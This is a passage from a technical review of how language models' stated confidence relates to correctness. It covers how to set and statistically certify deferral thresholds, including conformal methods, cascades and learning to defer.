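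Whether GPT-5.6 Sol had used up its search budget was a simpler signal and worked better. This happened in 25 of the 123 buried cases, and the model had to answer with what it had found. Only 11 of those answers were right, compared with 86 of the other 98. Deferring these 25 would raise accuracy to 87.8%. The model's stated confidence hardly reflected the problem, since it was 90 or more for at least 20 of the 25.

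Some of the confident errors in this study may be correct answers, because the grading program rejected right answers in unexpected formats, such as a date written differently. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the buried condition had a confidence of at least 80, but provisionally correcting the grading lowered that share to about 50%.

### Good ranking with very poor calibration

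*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model stated a probability for each, then tried to prove or disprove them all. The researchers dropped 13 that were already solved or badly formulated. For the remaining 87, the mean stated probability was 0.62, but the model solved only nine, or 10%. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51, while AUROC was 0.71.

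Both the ECE and the AUROC matter for deferral. The ECE measures how far the forecasts were from the actual solve rate, and they were six times too high on average. The AUROC measures how well they ranked the conjectures the model solved above those it didn't. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with a probability of at least 0.75 (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%), so the forecasts could help a mathematician choose which problems to try first. But a threshold of 0.9 would select only one conjecture, which the model failed to solve.

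The ranking result is uncertain because it depends on nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Even that range assumes the problems are independent, but several of the solved ones shared a proof method. The model made its forecasts before starting work. A rating given after a failed proof might be much lower, so the extreme overconfidence here may not carry over to ratings of finished answers.

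ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured calibration but not AUROC. They gave 15 models 200 private questions, three times each, and used the Brier score as their main measure. This is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better.

The Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and ranking, but a simple comparison can partly separate them. A model with accuracy a that states confidence a on every answer is calibrated and has a Brier score of a(1 − a). A model with the same accuracy can score lower only if its confidence carries some information about which answers are right. The last column of the table gives a(1 − a) for five of the models.

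| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a flat, calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but Claude Opus 4.6 gains more from its stated confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets more answers right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor calibration cancels any benefit from ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. The study compares every model with a score of 0.1875, which a random guesser would get by always stating 25% confidence, and five models do worse. That benchmark is misleading because a model that is right 58% of the time and always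 states 58% confidence would also do worse, with a score of 0.244.

The choice of questions probably makes ranking answers look easier than it is in many applications. A quarter of the questions are calculations that are easy for nearly all the models, and another quarter are unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model can rank many answers correctly just by telling these two types apart, which wouldn't be possible in a queue of similar customer service cases.

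### Near-perfect calibration with one-sided errors

In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 19 models judged whether each of 198 portraits was a photograph or AI-generated and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most of the 14 models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. Of the five newer models tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

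These gaps use an accuracy figure that gives photographs and AI-generated images equal weight, although two thirds of the 198 portraits were AI-generated. When every portrait counts equally, GPT-5.6 Sol judged 180 correctly (90.9%) and Fable 5 judged 183 correctly (92.4%). If mean confidence also weights every portrait equally, GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 2 points and Fable 5 was underconfident by more than 9. Both results are still a large improvement on the worst June models.

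Ranking also improved. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was on average 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was 12.4 points higher. In June, the differences ranged from −4.1 to 7.8. But AUROC also depends on how much confidence varies within each group. A gap of 8.5 points separates right answers from wrong ones well if confidence varies by two or three points within each group, and poorly if it varies by 20.

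Average calibration also hides how one-sided the errors were. The accuracy on each type of image implies that 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 errors were AI-generated portraits that it called real. Its "real" verdicts were therefore wrong 21% of the time and its "AI" verdicts 1% of the time. All 15 of Fable 5's errors were the opposite mistake of calling a photograph AI-generated. An operator using GPT-5.6 Sol could defer the "real" verdicts, though these error rates would change with the proportion of AI-generated images.

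### A threshold of 0.9 on medical questions

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports coverage and accuracy at fixed thresholds as well as both measures of confidence. It compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI that, like GLiDE, returns a probability for each option without writing text. GPT-6 Sol had to state a probability for every option, and the probabilities had to add up to 1. The questions came from medical examinations (MetaMedQA), research abstracts (PubMedQA) and difficult published cases (DiagnosisArena). The GPT-6 Sol results are for its default reasoning setting.

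| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 0.9 | Accuracy of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (1,373) | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| MetaMedQA (1,373) | Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| PubMedQA (500) | GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.732 | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| PubMedQA (500) | Jev | 78.4% | 0.141 | 0.766 | 76.8% | 87.8% |
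| DiagnosisArena (915) | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.768 | 71.1% | 91.1% |
| DiagnosisArena (915) | Jev | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.645 | 17.3% | 75.9% |

At a confidence threshold of 0.9 on MetaMedQA, 6.6% of the answers Jev keeps are wrong, compared with 14.1% of GPT-6 Sol's, but Jev keeps far fewer answers. With a higher threshold, GPT-6 Sol would keep 52.8% of its answers and 5.8% of those would be wrong, about the same as Jev. Most of the difference at 0.9 therefore comes from GPT-6 Sol's inflated confidence scores, which a better threshold can correct for.

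MetaMedQA includes 162 questions to which the right response is "I don't know or cannot answer", including 100 about an organ that doesn't exist. The prompt did not warn GPT-6 Sol that a question might be unanswerable, and the model chose that response for only 14 of the 162. These questions made up 12% of the test but produced 148 of the model's 237 errors. Only 57 errors of any kind had a stated probability below 0.9, so at least 91 of the 148 were systematically overconfident errors that would pass the threshold.

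### Task, model or format

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from the task. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on the original MedQA examination questions, from which MetaMedQA derives. At a threshold of 0.9, 1.7% of the answers Jev kept were wrong, compared with 6.6% on MetaMedQA, 12.2% on PubMedQA and 24.1% on DiagnosisArena. Jev produces its probabilities directly, so differences in prompting for confidence cannot explain this variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence shows a similar pattern. It was about 16 points too high on financial documents in a clean folder and about 2 points too high on portraits.

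The reliability of stated confidence also depends on the model. On the same financial documents, Fable 5 was overconfident by only about 2 points. Freyer and colleagues compared 13 decision models on the same questions and found error rates at the 0.9 threshold ranging from 1.7% to 12.8%. A threshold chosen for one model and task can therefore give a very different error rate with another model or task.

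The effect of format is less clear, because most of these studies changed the task and the wording together. Turning GPT-6 Sol's reasoning off made little difference on MetaMedQA, where AUROC was 0.82 without reasoning and 0.80 with it. Results conflict on whether stated confidence is a better signal than token probabilities. On PubMedQA, with reasoning off, GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.56 for the token probabilities of the same answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found the reverse in four other models without reasoning, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

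### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran's main question was what stated confidence measures. The experiment had two phases:

1. The model answers a question and then, in a separate step, rates its confidence. Nothing in the prompt mentions a later decision.
2. The model sees its answer again and chooses whether to commit to it, which sends it to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which sends "I don't know".

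The first-phase confidence rating then has two AUROCs, one measuring how well it separates right answers from wrong ones and the other how well it separates answers the model commits to from those it withholds. Kumaran compared the two for eight models, four of them reasoning models, on up to four question sets. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, stated confidence predicted the decision to commit or withhold better than it predicted correctness, by an average AUROC difference of 0.16. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

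That difference alone doesn't prove that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model states a rough estimate of its chance of being right, and abstains whenever that estimate is below 60, its stated confidence will predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly.

To rule this out, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence and fitted a line to predict stated confidence from it. The residual is the stated confidence minus this prediction. If the line predicts 85 for two answers with the same token probability, but the model states 95 for one and 75 for the other, the residuals are +10 and −10. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should predict neither outcome. If it contained extra evidence about correctness, answers with higher residuals should be more likely to be right.

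In the four models without reasoning, the part of stated confidence not explained by token probability predicted whether the model later committed to its answer with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49. So when a model stated more confidence than its token probabilities implied, it was more likely to commit to the answer, but the answer was no more likely to be right. The part of token probability not explained by stated confidence still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

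Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions don't seem to explain why correctness was harder to predict than a decision, because they affect token probabilities in the same way, and those showed no comparable gap. A more serious weakness is that the method needs token probability to be a good stand-in for evidence. In reasoning models it often isn't, and stated confidence ranked answers better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both measures. The finding is therefore less secure for reasoning models, which many companies now use.

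Evidence from Google's Gemma 4 supports the same conclusion. Probes of the model's activations just after it answered, before it was told it would have to commit or abstain, predicted its later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94. They predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

This matters for deferral because a model may commit most firmly to the errors it repeats on every sample. If stated confidence mainly tracks commitment, those errors will tend to receive high confidence. Kumaran didn't analyse repeated errors separately. Stated confidence still had some value in the study, where its AUROC for correctness reached 0.77 in some combinations.

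### Confidence from past outcomes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, propose correcting stated confidence with a record of how the model did on earlier tasks. Their method, XConf, stores each past task with the model's stated confidence, the graded outcome and a short lesson that the model wrote after learning the outcome. For a new task, it works as follows:

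1. The model completes the task, reflects on its solution and states a confidence.
2. The system finds the 50 past tasks that are most similar in content and stated confidence. It learns its measure of similarity from graded tasks, so that tasks count as similar if they tend to succeed or fail together.
3. The share of those 50 that succeeded is the first estimate.
4. The model reads the retrieved records, looks for a recurring mistake and states a new confidence.
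5. The final score is the average of the two estimates.

Suppose the shop's model outputs "refund" for a damaged television with a confidence of 0.97. If it was right in only 10 of the 50 most similar cases, the first estimate is 0.20. If the model then lowers its confidence to 0.50, the final score is 0.35 and the case goes to staff. An answer about clothing with the same initial confidence can keep a high score.

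The method depends on having enough similar cases. If the record contained only 12 electronics cases, all wrong, and the other 38 retrieved cases were 95% right, the first estimate would be about 0.72. The model might also overlook the pattern when reading the records. A new kind of systematic error would not appear in the record.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on nine benchmarks. XConf, which needs only one generated answer, had an AUROC at least as high as that of agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons. Those comparisons exclude the three agent benchmarks, where running every task ten times was impractical. XConf also had the advantage of learning from graded outcomes, which sample agreement does not use. The study also included other methods that learn from the same outcomes, such as recalibration and a trained verifier.

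Withholding the least confident 10% of agents' results raised the success rate by up to 8.7 percentage points. The typical gain is probably far smaller, because the maximum possible gain depends on the original success rate. If every withheld result were a failure, the gain would be 8.9 points at a success rate of 80%, the highest for any model on an agent benchmark, but only 4.4 points at 40%. XConf also worked poorly with another model's record when the two models made different errors, so an operator who changes models may need to build a new record.

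### Whether models act on their own confidence

A system could also leave deferral to the model by telling it to answer only when it is sure enough. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* suggests this is risky. It found that models almost never abstained, even under extreme penalties for wrong answers.

Overconfidence explains only part of that result. Suppose a model states 0.98 confidence in every answer but is right 83% of the time, and the penalty for abstaining is 1. By Chow's rule, it should abstain when the penalty for an error exceeds about 6. Going by its stated confidence, it would abstain only when that penalty exceeds 50. Between 6 and 50, the model could follow its stated confidence exactly and still answer far too often. Above 50, even its stated confidence implies abstaining, so a model that keeps answering isn't using that confidence to weigh the penalty.

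Kumaran's results seem to conflict with this. In every combination of model and question set, models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and their stated confidence helped predict when they would abstain. There is also causal evidence from Gemma 4, where steering with a vector associated with stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran also cites earlier work that changed abstention with a vector derived from token probabilities.

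The two sets of results can both hold because the experiments test different parts of the decision. Kumaran's AUROC measures how well confidence predicts which answers a model withholds, while the penalty experiment tests whether the model withholds more answers when the penalty for errors rises. Suppose a model always withholds the six answers in every hundred about which it is least confident. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, yet it withholds the same answers whether the penalty for an error is 2 or 200. Steering shows that changing a model's internal state can change its decision, but not that a penalty written in the prompt produces such a change.

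Some instructions do affect how often models abstain. In Kumaran's study, models abstained less when the prompt omitted a sentence urging caution. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite earlier work on MetaMedQA in which GPT-4o recognised 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with an ordinary prompt and 44% to 52% when the prompt warned that such questions might appear. Models may therefore respond more readily to a description of the problem than to a numerical penalty. Varying the penalty in Kumaran's second phase, with the same models and questions, would test this directly.

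Until someone runs that test, it is safer to ask the model for a confidence score and have the surrounding software compare it with a threshold. The operator can then raise the threshold when errors become more harmful, without relying on the model to do so.

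## Setting a threshold and certifying its error rate

An operator can set a deferral threshold from how much worse an error is than a deferral, from the workload that staff can handle, or from a limit on the error rate among kept answers. Only the third method controls that error rate when scores are overconfident, and it requires labelled cases.

### Costs, workload or error rate

Chow's rule computes the threshold from the losses assigned to errors and deferrals. It needs no labelled data, but it relies on calibrated scores.

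Setting a threshold to meet a target deferral rate requires neither labels nor calibrated scores. If staff can take 30% of the cases, the operator picks the value that 30% of recent scores fall below. Inflating all the scores equally doesn't change which cases are deferred, because the threshold rises with them. But the threshold doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so deferring more cases can raise the error rate among the rest. In the 1,000-answer example, where the 500 most confident answers include 40 of the 100 errors, deferring 50% of the cases instead of 20% raises that rate from 5% to 8%. The deferral rate is also hard to control when the scores have few distinct values. If 40% of the answers have a stated confidence of 95, the system must defer all of them, keep all of them or choose among them at random.

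The third method starts from a target selective risk α and looks for a threshold that meets it on a calibration set. A small group of kept answers may contain few errors by luck, so the operator computes an upper bound instead of relying on the observed error rate alone. The bound is the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the number of errors observed.

### From a count of errors to a certificate

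Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a version of this procedure, called CIC, that works with any score a language model can supply. For a confidence score, the steps are as follows:

1. Choose the target α, the accepted chance δ that the certificate is wrong, and a list of K candidate thresholds, all before looking at the calibration outcomes.
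2. Run the model on the labelled cases, mark each answer right or wrong, and sort the answers by score.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the kept answers, n, and the errors among them, k.
4. Compute the upper bound b on the true error rate from n and k, using δ/K as the accepted chance of error.
5. Return the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α. If there isn't one, report that the target is unattainable with this model and score.

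The bound in step 4, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of b that solves

Σ C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ/K, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors among n answers if the true error rate is b. With no errors and a single candidate threshold, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. For 300 kept answers and δ = 0.05, b is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1.0%. Three errors among the 300 raise the bound to about 2.6%, although the observed rate is only 1%.

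Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. The table compares the two formulas at 95% confidence. The column for ten candidates uses δ/10.

| Kept answers | Errors | Observed rate | Exact bound, one candidate | Exact bound, ten candidates | Hoeffding bound, one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
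| 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 9.3% |

The Hoeffding bound is far looser than the exact bound at low error rates, so the exact bound is the better choice whenever answers are either right or wrong. Even with the exact bound, certifying an error rate of α at a single threshold takes about 3/α kept answers if all of them are correct, or about 3,000 for a target of 0.1%. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, and ten questions about the same parcel provide less evidence than ten questions about different parcels.

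### Testing several thresholds

A threshold with a true error rate above α has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If an operator tests ten such thresholds and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. Neighbouring thresholds keep mostly the same answers, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still exceed 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ, here 5%, by the number of candidates, which keeps the overall chance to at most 5%.

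Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a preset list of thresholds with this correction. However, the algorithm printed in their paper tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and tests each at the full δ, so software that follows it does not have the guarantee.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) generalize the problem in *Learn then Test*. For each candidate setting, they test the null hypothesis that its true risk exceeds the target, and the system may use only settings for which the calibration data reject it. Besides Bonferroni, they recommend fixed-sequence testing, which tests the candidates in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains why this needs no correction for multiple testing. To accept any bad threshold, the procedure must first accept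 the earliest bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Fixed-sequence testing usually runs from the strictest threshold to the loosest because stricter thresholds are normally safer, but confident errors can make them riskier. Suppose the 1,000 answers are the calibration set, the target error rate is 7.5%, and ten preset thresholds keep the top 100, the top 200 and so on. The top 100 include eight errors, which gives a bound of 14%, so fixed-sequence testing stops at the first threshold and certifies none. With a Bonferroni correction, all ten are tested, and the threshold keeping the top 800 passes with a corrected bound of 7.3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting the sequence at several points and dividing δ among them, or using separate data to choose the order. Either method could certify the top-800 threshold here, as long as the operator doesn't use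 the calibration results to choose the starting point.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents an earlier method, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), which also relies on stricter thresholds being safer. SGR runs a binary search over the sorted scores, moving to a lower threshold if the bound is below the target and to a higher one otherwise. With 1,000 cases this takes ten tests, so SGR divides δ by 10. In the same example, it starts with the top 500, which fail with a bound of 11.6%, and then tries ever smaller groups. It finishes by keeping one answer, with a bound of 99.5%, and never tests the top 800. Geifman and El-Yaniv mention in a footnote that the bound can end up far from the target if the score is badly skewed, so an operator should check the bound that SGR returns before using the threshold.

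The SGR proof also assumes each tested threshold was fixed in advance, but the search picks later thresholds based on earlier results from the same data. Testing a preset list of thresholds avoids this problem.

A preset list with Bonferroni also lets an operator change the target after seeing the results. All K bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ, so an operator who finds that no threshold meets a 5% target can look at the bounds and settle for 7.5%. Adding new thresholds after seeing the results requires a larger correction or fresh data.

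### The certificate does not depend on calibration

If new cases resemble the calibration set, the certificate holds no matter how overconfident the scores are. The procedure uses the scores only to decide which answers to keep, then counts how many of those are wrong. If the same answers are kept, the count and the bound are the same whether the threshold is 0.6 or 0.9999. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore assume nothing about the score. But if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well, the system has to defer more cases to meet the target error rate, or no threshold can be certified.

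Kotte (2026) tested this in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* with six open models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while average error ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task. Kotte looked for certified thresholds in 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20% and δ = 0.1. The most successful of three bounds certified thresholds for 80 combinations, and none of those exceeded its target on the test data. When Kotte repeated the experiment with five random splits, one of 409 certified thresholds exceeded its target.

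Only 80 of the combinations (11%) received a certificate, and 72 of those were among the 88 where the error varied least from case to case. On hard tasks, the models made too many errors to meet the targets. But the search method probably also reduced the number of certificates. Kotte's scan starts at the strictest threshold that keeps at least 20 answers and stops at the first failure. With the Hoeffding bound in that study and a 10% target, a threshold that keeps fewer than 150 answers fails even if they are all correct. A score with many distinct values could therefore fail at the first step because few answers had the highest scores.

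Geifman and El-Yaniv used maximum class probability as the confidence score for an image classifier that was 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. They chose thresholds on about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. For a target error rate of 1% with 99.9% confidence, the system kept 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those.

The reported bound for that threshold, 0.99%, is lower than the paper's formula gives. The reported figures imply about 31 errors among the 3,911 calibration images kept. At 99.9% confidence, the formula then gives a bound of about 1.3%, or 1.5% after correcting for the 13 steps of the search. The test result shows that the method came close to its target, but a calibration set of that size can't support the stated guarantee.

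### The least possible deferral

Let μ be the model's error rate on all cases, α the target error rate and c the coverage. If μ is above α, the model has to defer some cases even with a perfect confidence score.

1. The system defers a share 1 − c of the cases. At best, every one of them is an error.
2. The errors that remain then make up at least μ − (1 − c) of all cases.
3. To meet the target, the kept errors can make up at most αc of all cases, so μ − (1 − c) ≤ αc.
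4. Rearranging gives c ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α), so the share deferred is at least 1 − (1 − μ)/(1 − α) = (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte calls this minimum deferral rate the abstention floor. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had an error rate of 24% when extracting names from news text. For a 10% target, the floor is (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 15.6%. In 1,000 cases, deferring cases with a perfect confidence score would remove 156 of the 240 errors and leave 84 errors in 844 answers, or about 10%. On Natural Questions, where five smaller models averaged an 80.4% error rate, the floor for the same target is 78.2%. An operator can compute the floor from the overall error rate before choosing a score or a bound, and may find that the model isn't worth using for the task.

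When answers are graded right or wrong, imperfect ranking is the only reason a target requires deferral beyond the floor. A certified system also defers some answers as a safety margin because its calibration set is finite. Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier had an overall error rate of about 6.5%, so the floor for a 1% target was 5.5%, but the system deferred 21.4%. Its test error rate was only slightly below 1%, so most of the extra deferral came from imperfect ranking.

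The 1,000-answer example shows how poor ranking can make a target unreachable. The model gets 10% wrong, so the minimum deferral rate for a 4% target is (0.10 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or 6.25%. A perfect ranking would meet the target by deferring about 63 answers, all of them errors. But with the actual score, no threshold brings the error rate below 5%, and a larger calibration set would not change that. The procedure should report that no threshold passes, and the operator needs a better score, a better model or a looser target.

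Combining existing scores may not be enough. Kotte trained a formula to combine up to six signals, including token probabilities and agreement between samples. The formula raised AUROC by 0.004 on average, but it produced no certificate for any model and data set pair where a single score had failed to produce one.

### Guarantees over all cases

Conformal prediction also gives a guarantee for any model, but the guarantee applies to a set of possible answers. The set includes the right answer in at least 1 − α of cases, and a set without it is a miss. Papers on the subject call the share of sets that include the right answer "coverage", which is not the same as the share of answers a system keeps.

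The guarantee is marginal, so it averages over all cases, both kept and deferred. A limit on selective risk is selection-conditional, because it applies only to the kept answers. Suppose prediction sets miss the right answer in 10% of cases, and the system keeps the half whose sets contain a single answer. If all the misses fall in that half, 20% of the kept answers are wrong. Misses are likely to fall there, because a set of three options is more likely to include the right answer than a set of one. In general, a marginal limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/c among kept answers at coverage c.

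*Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives another kind of marginal guarantee. Its system passes technical questions from a small model to a larger one or to a human expert, and chooses its thresholds by multiple testing, as in *Learn then Test*. The guarantee limits the share of all questions that get a wrong final answer, assuming the expert is always right. With a 5% limit and 80% of questions going to experts, a quarter of the automatic answers could be wrong. That may be acceptable to a company that wants to limit its total mistakes, but a customer who receives an automatic answer has much weaker protection than the 5% suggests.

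Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from misses to other losses. It limits the expected loss on the next case, provided that the loss never increases as the threshold gets stricter. Keeping a wrong answer is a loss of this kind, since deferring more cases can't increase the number of wrong answers kept. Selective risk, however, can rise as the threshold gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Replacing each loss with a version that never increases restores the guarantee, but the result is only useful if the original loss was already close to never increasing.

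*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees that don't require the loss to be monotonic, and applies them to selective image classification. The guarantees are looser when the calibration algorithm is less stable.

Another method, Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC), restates a limit on selective risk as a limit on an average. Each correct answer the system keeps counts as −α, each wrong answer it keeps counts as 1 − α, and each deferred case counts as zero. The average of these values is zero or less exactly when selective risk is at most α. If α is 10%, nine correct answers offset one wrong one. LEC uses the loosest threshold at which the values sum to −1 or less over the calibration set.

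*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where this rule fails. With 25 calibration cases and a 20% target, the expected error rate among kept answers was 20.8%. The excess is small, but it disproves the claimed guarantee. Picking the loosest threshold that looks safe favours thresholds that look safer than they are, and LEC's fixed margin of 1 isn't always large enough to correct for this.

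Their corrected method starts from a threshold certified on separate data and loosens it by a limited amount. It can be very cautious. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-32B had an overall error rate of about 16%, so answering everything would have met a 20% target. The less cautious of two versions still kept only 77.5% of the answers, with an error rate of 7.8%. *Learn then Test* kept more answers than this version in 51 of 60 comparisons.

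*Learn then Test* gives 95% confidence that the threshold an operator is about to use keeps the error rate within the limit. The corrected method limits only the average error rate across possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set could still produce a threshold that exceeds the limit.

### When a repeated error gives a single-answer set

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses the size of a conformal set to decide when a small model should pass a multiple-choice question to a larger one. The small model answers each question 16 times, and each option's score is 1 minus its share of those answers. The method then sets a cut-off q so that, on the calibration questions, a fraction of about 1 − α of the correct answers score at or below q. For a new question, the set contains every option that scores at most q, and the system accepts the small model's answer if the set has exactly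 one member.

In the paper's example, option A appears ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. Their scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. With q = 0.50, the set is {A} and the system accepts A. With q = 0.80, the set is {A, B} and the system passes the question to the larger model.

This works if the model's answers vary when it is wrong. Suppose the shop's model outputs "refund" in all 16 samples for a damaged television, when the policy is to replace it. "Refund" scores 0 and "replace" scores 1. For any q below 1, the set contains only "refund", and the system accepts it as a clear case. If q is 1, the set contains every option for every question, and the system defers everything, so no value of q defers the damaged electronics but accepts other cases.

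The target α determines whether the system accepts wrong refunds or keeps nothing. Suppose the samples never contain the right answer for damaged electronics, which make up 3% of the cases, but always contain it for the others. With α = 0.10, q is below 1 and the system accepts every wrong refund. With α = 0.02, the right answer is missing more often than the target allows, so q is 1 and the system keeps nothing.

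Something similar seems to have happened on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten options. With α = 0.10, the small Llama model's typical set contained all ten options, and the system accepted none of its answers. Sixteen samples would rarely include all ten options, so q must have been 1. For roughly 10% or more of the calibration questions, then, none of the samples contained the right answer, though the wrong answers may have differed from each other.

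Dou and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a wrong answer is at most Kα, where K is the number of models in the cascade. This probability is over all questions, not just those with accepted answers. Limiting the error rate among accepted answers to α requires a further assumption, that single-answer sets miss the correct answer no more often than sets in general. Repeated errors violate this assumption if they are common enough among accepted answers.

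The published results don't show how often that happens, because the experiment records don't separate out the accepted questions. On MedMCQA, a set of medical examination questions, the small Llama model accepted 22.0% of the questions with α = 0.10. Its conformal guarantee would allow misses on 10% of all questions, so up to 45% of the accepted answers could be wrong. Over the whole cascade, 13.0% of the prediction sets missed the right answer, above the 10% target but within the proven limit of 20%.

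Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, choose a threshold similarly for long texts. Their system splits a text into claims and replaces those with low confidence by vaguer ones, such as a year of birth instead of an exact date. For each calibration claim, they find the lowest threshold at which the resulting version is correct, then set the system's threshold at a quantile of these values. A false claim with high confidence is replaced only if the threshold is very high. If such claims are rarer than the target error rate, the chosen threshold can leave them all unchanged. If they are more common, the threshold has to rise above their confidence scores, and many true claims also lose detail.

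Across 500 runs on each of two sets of prompts, the error rate was usually close to the target. One set had 183 prompts for biographies, and each run used about 55 of them for calibration. The biographies contain many claims, but claims from the same biography are likely to share errors, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of claims.

A cascade can still use set size or agreement between samples and have a guarantee for the answers it keeps. The operator lists several acceptance rules in advance, such as agreement in at least 12, 14 or 16 of the 16 samples, and applies the binomial procedure to the errors each rule accepts on the calibration set. A wrong answer that the model repeats across samples counts against every rule that accepts it. If 8% of the answers with full agreement are wrong, a rule based on agreement alone can have an error rate below 8% only if answers with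 less agreement are more accurate.

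## Learning the deferral rule from labelled outcomes

A certified threshold can limit the error rate among kept answers, but it can't change the order of the scores. Learning to defer replaces the threshold with a rule trained on cases that record the correct answer, the model's answer and the second decision-maker's answer. The second decision-maker is called the expert, whether it is a person or a larger model.

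### The optimal rule

Let η(x) again be the chance that the model is right on case x, and π(x) the chance that the expert is. Let κ be the cost of asking the expert, measured in errors. With a loss of 20 for an error and 1 for a deferral, κ is 1/20, or 0.05. The expected loss is 1 − η(x) from keeping the answer and 1 − π(x) + κ from deferring, so deferring is better when

π(x) − η(x) > κ

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a cascade of two models. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) had already proved it for a model and an expert when deferring has no cost. With more than two models, the best choice is the model with the lowest sum of error probability and cost.

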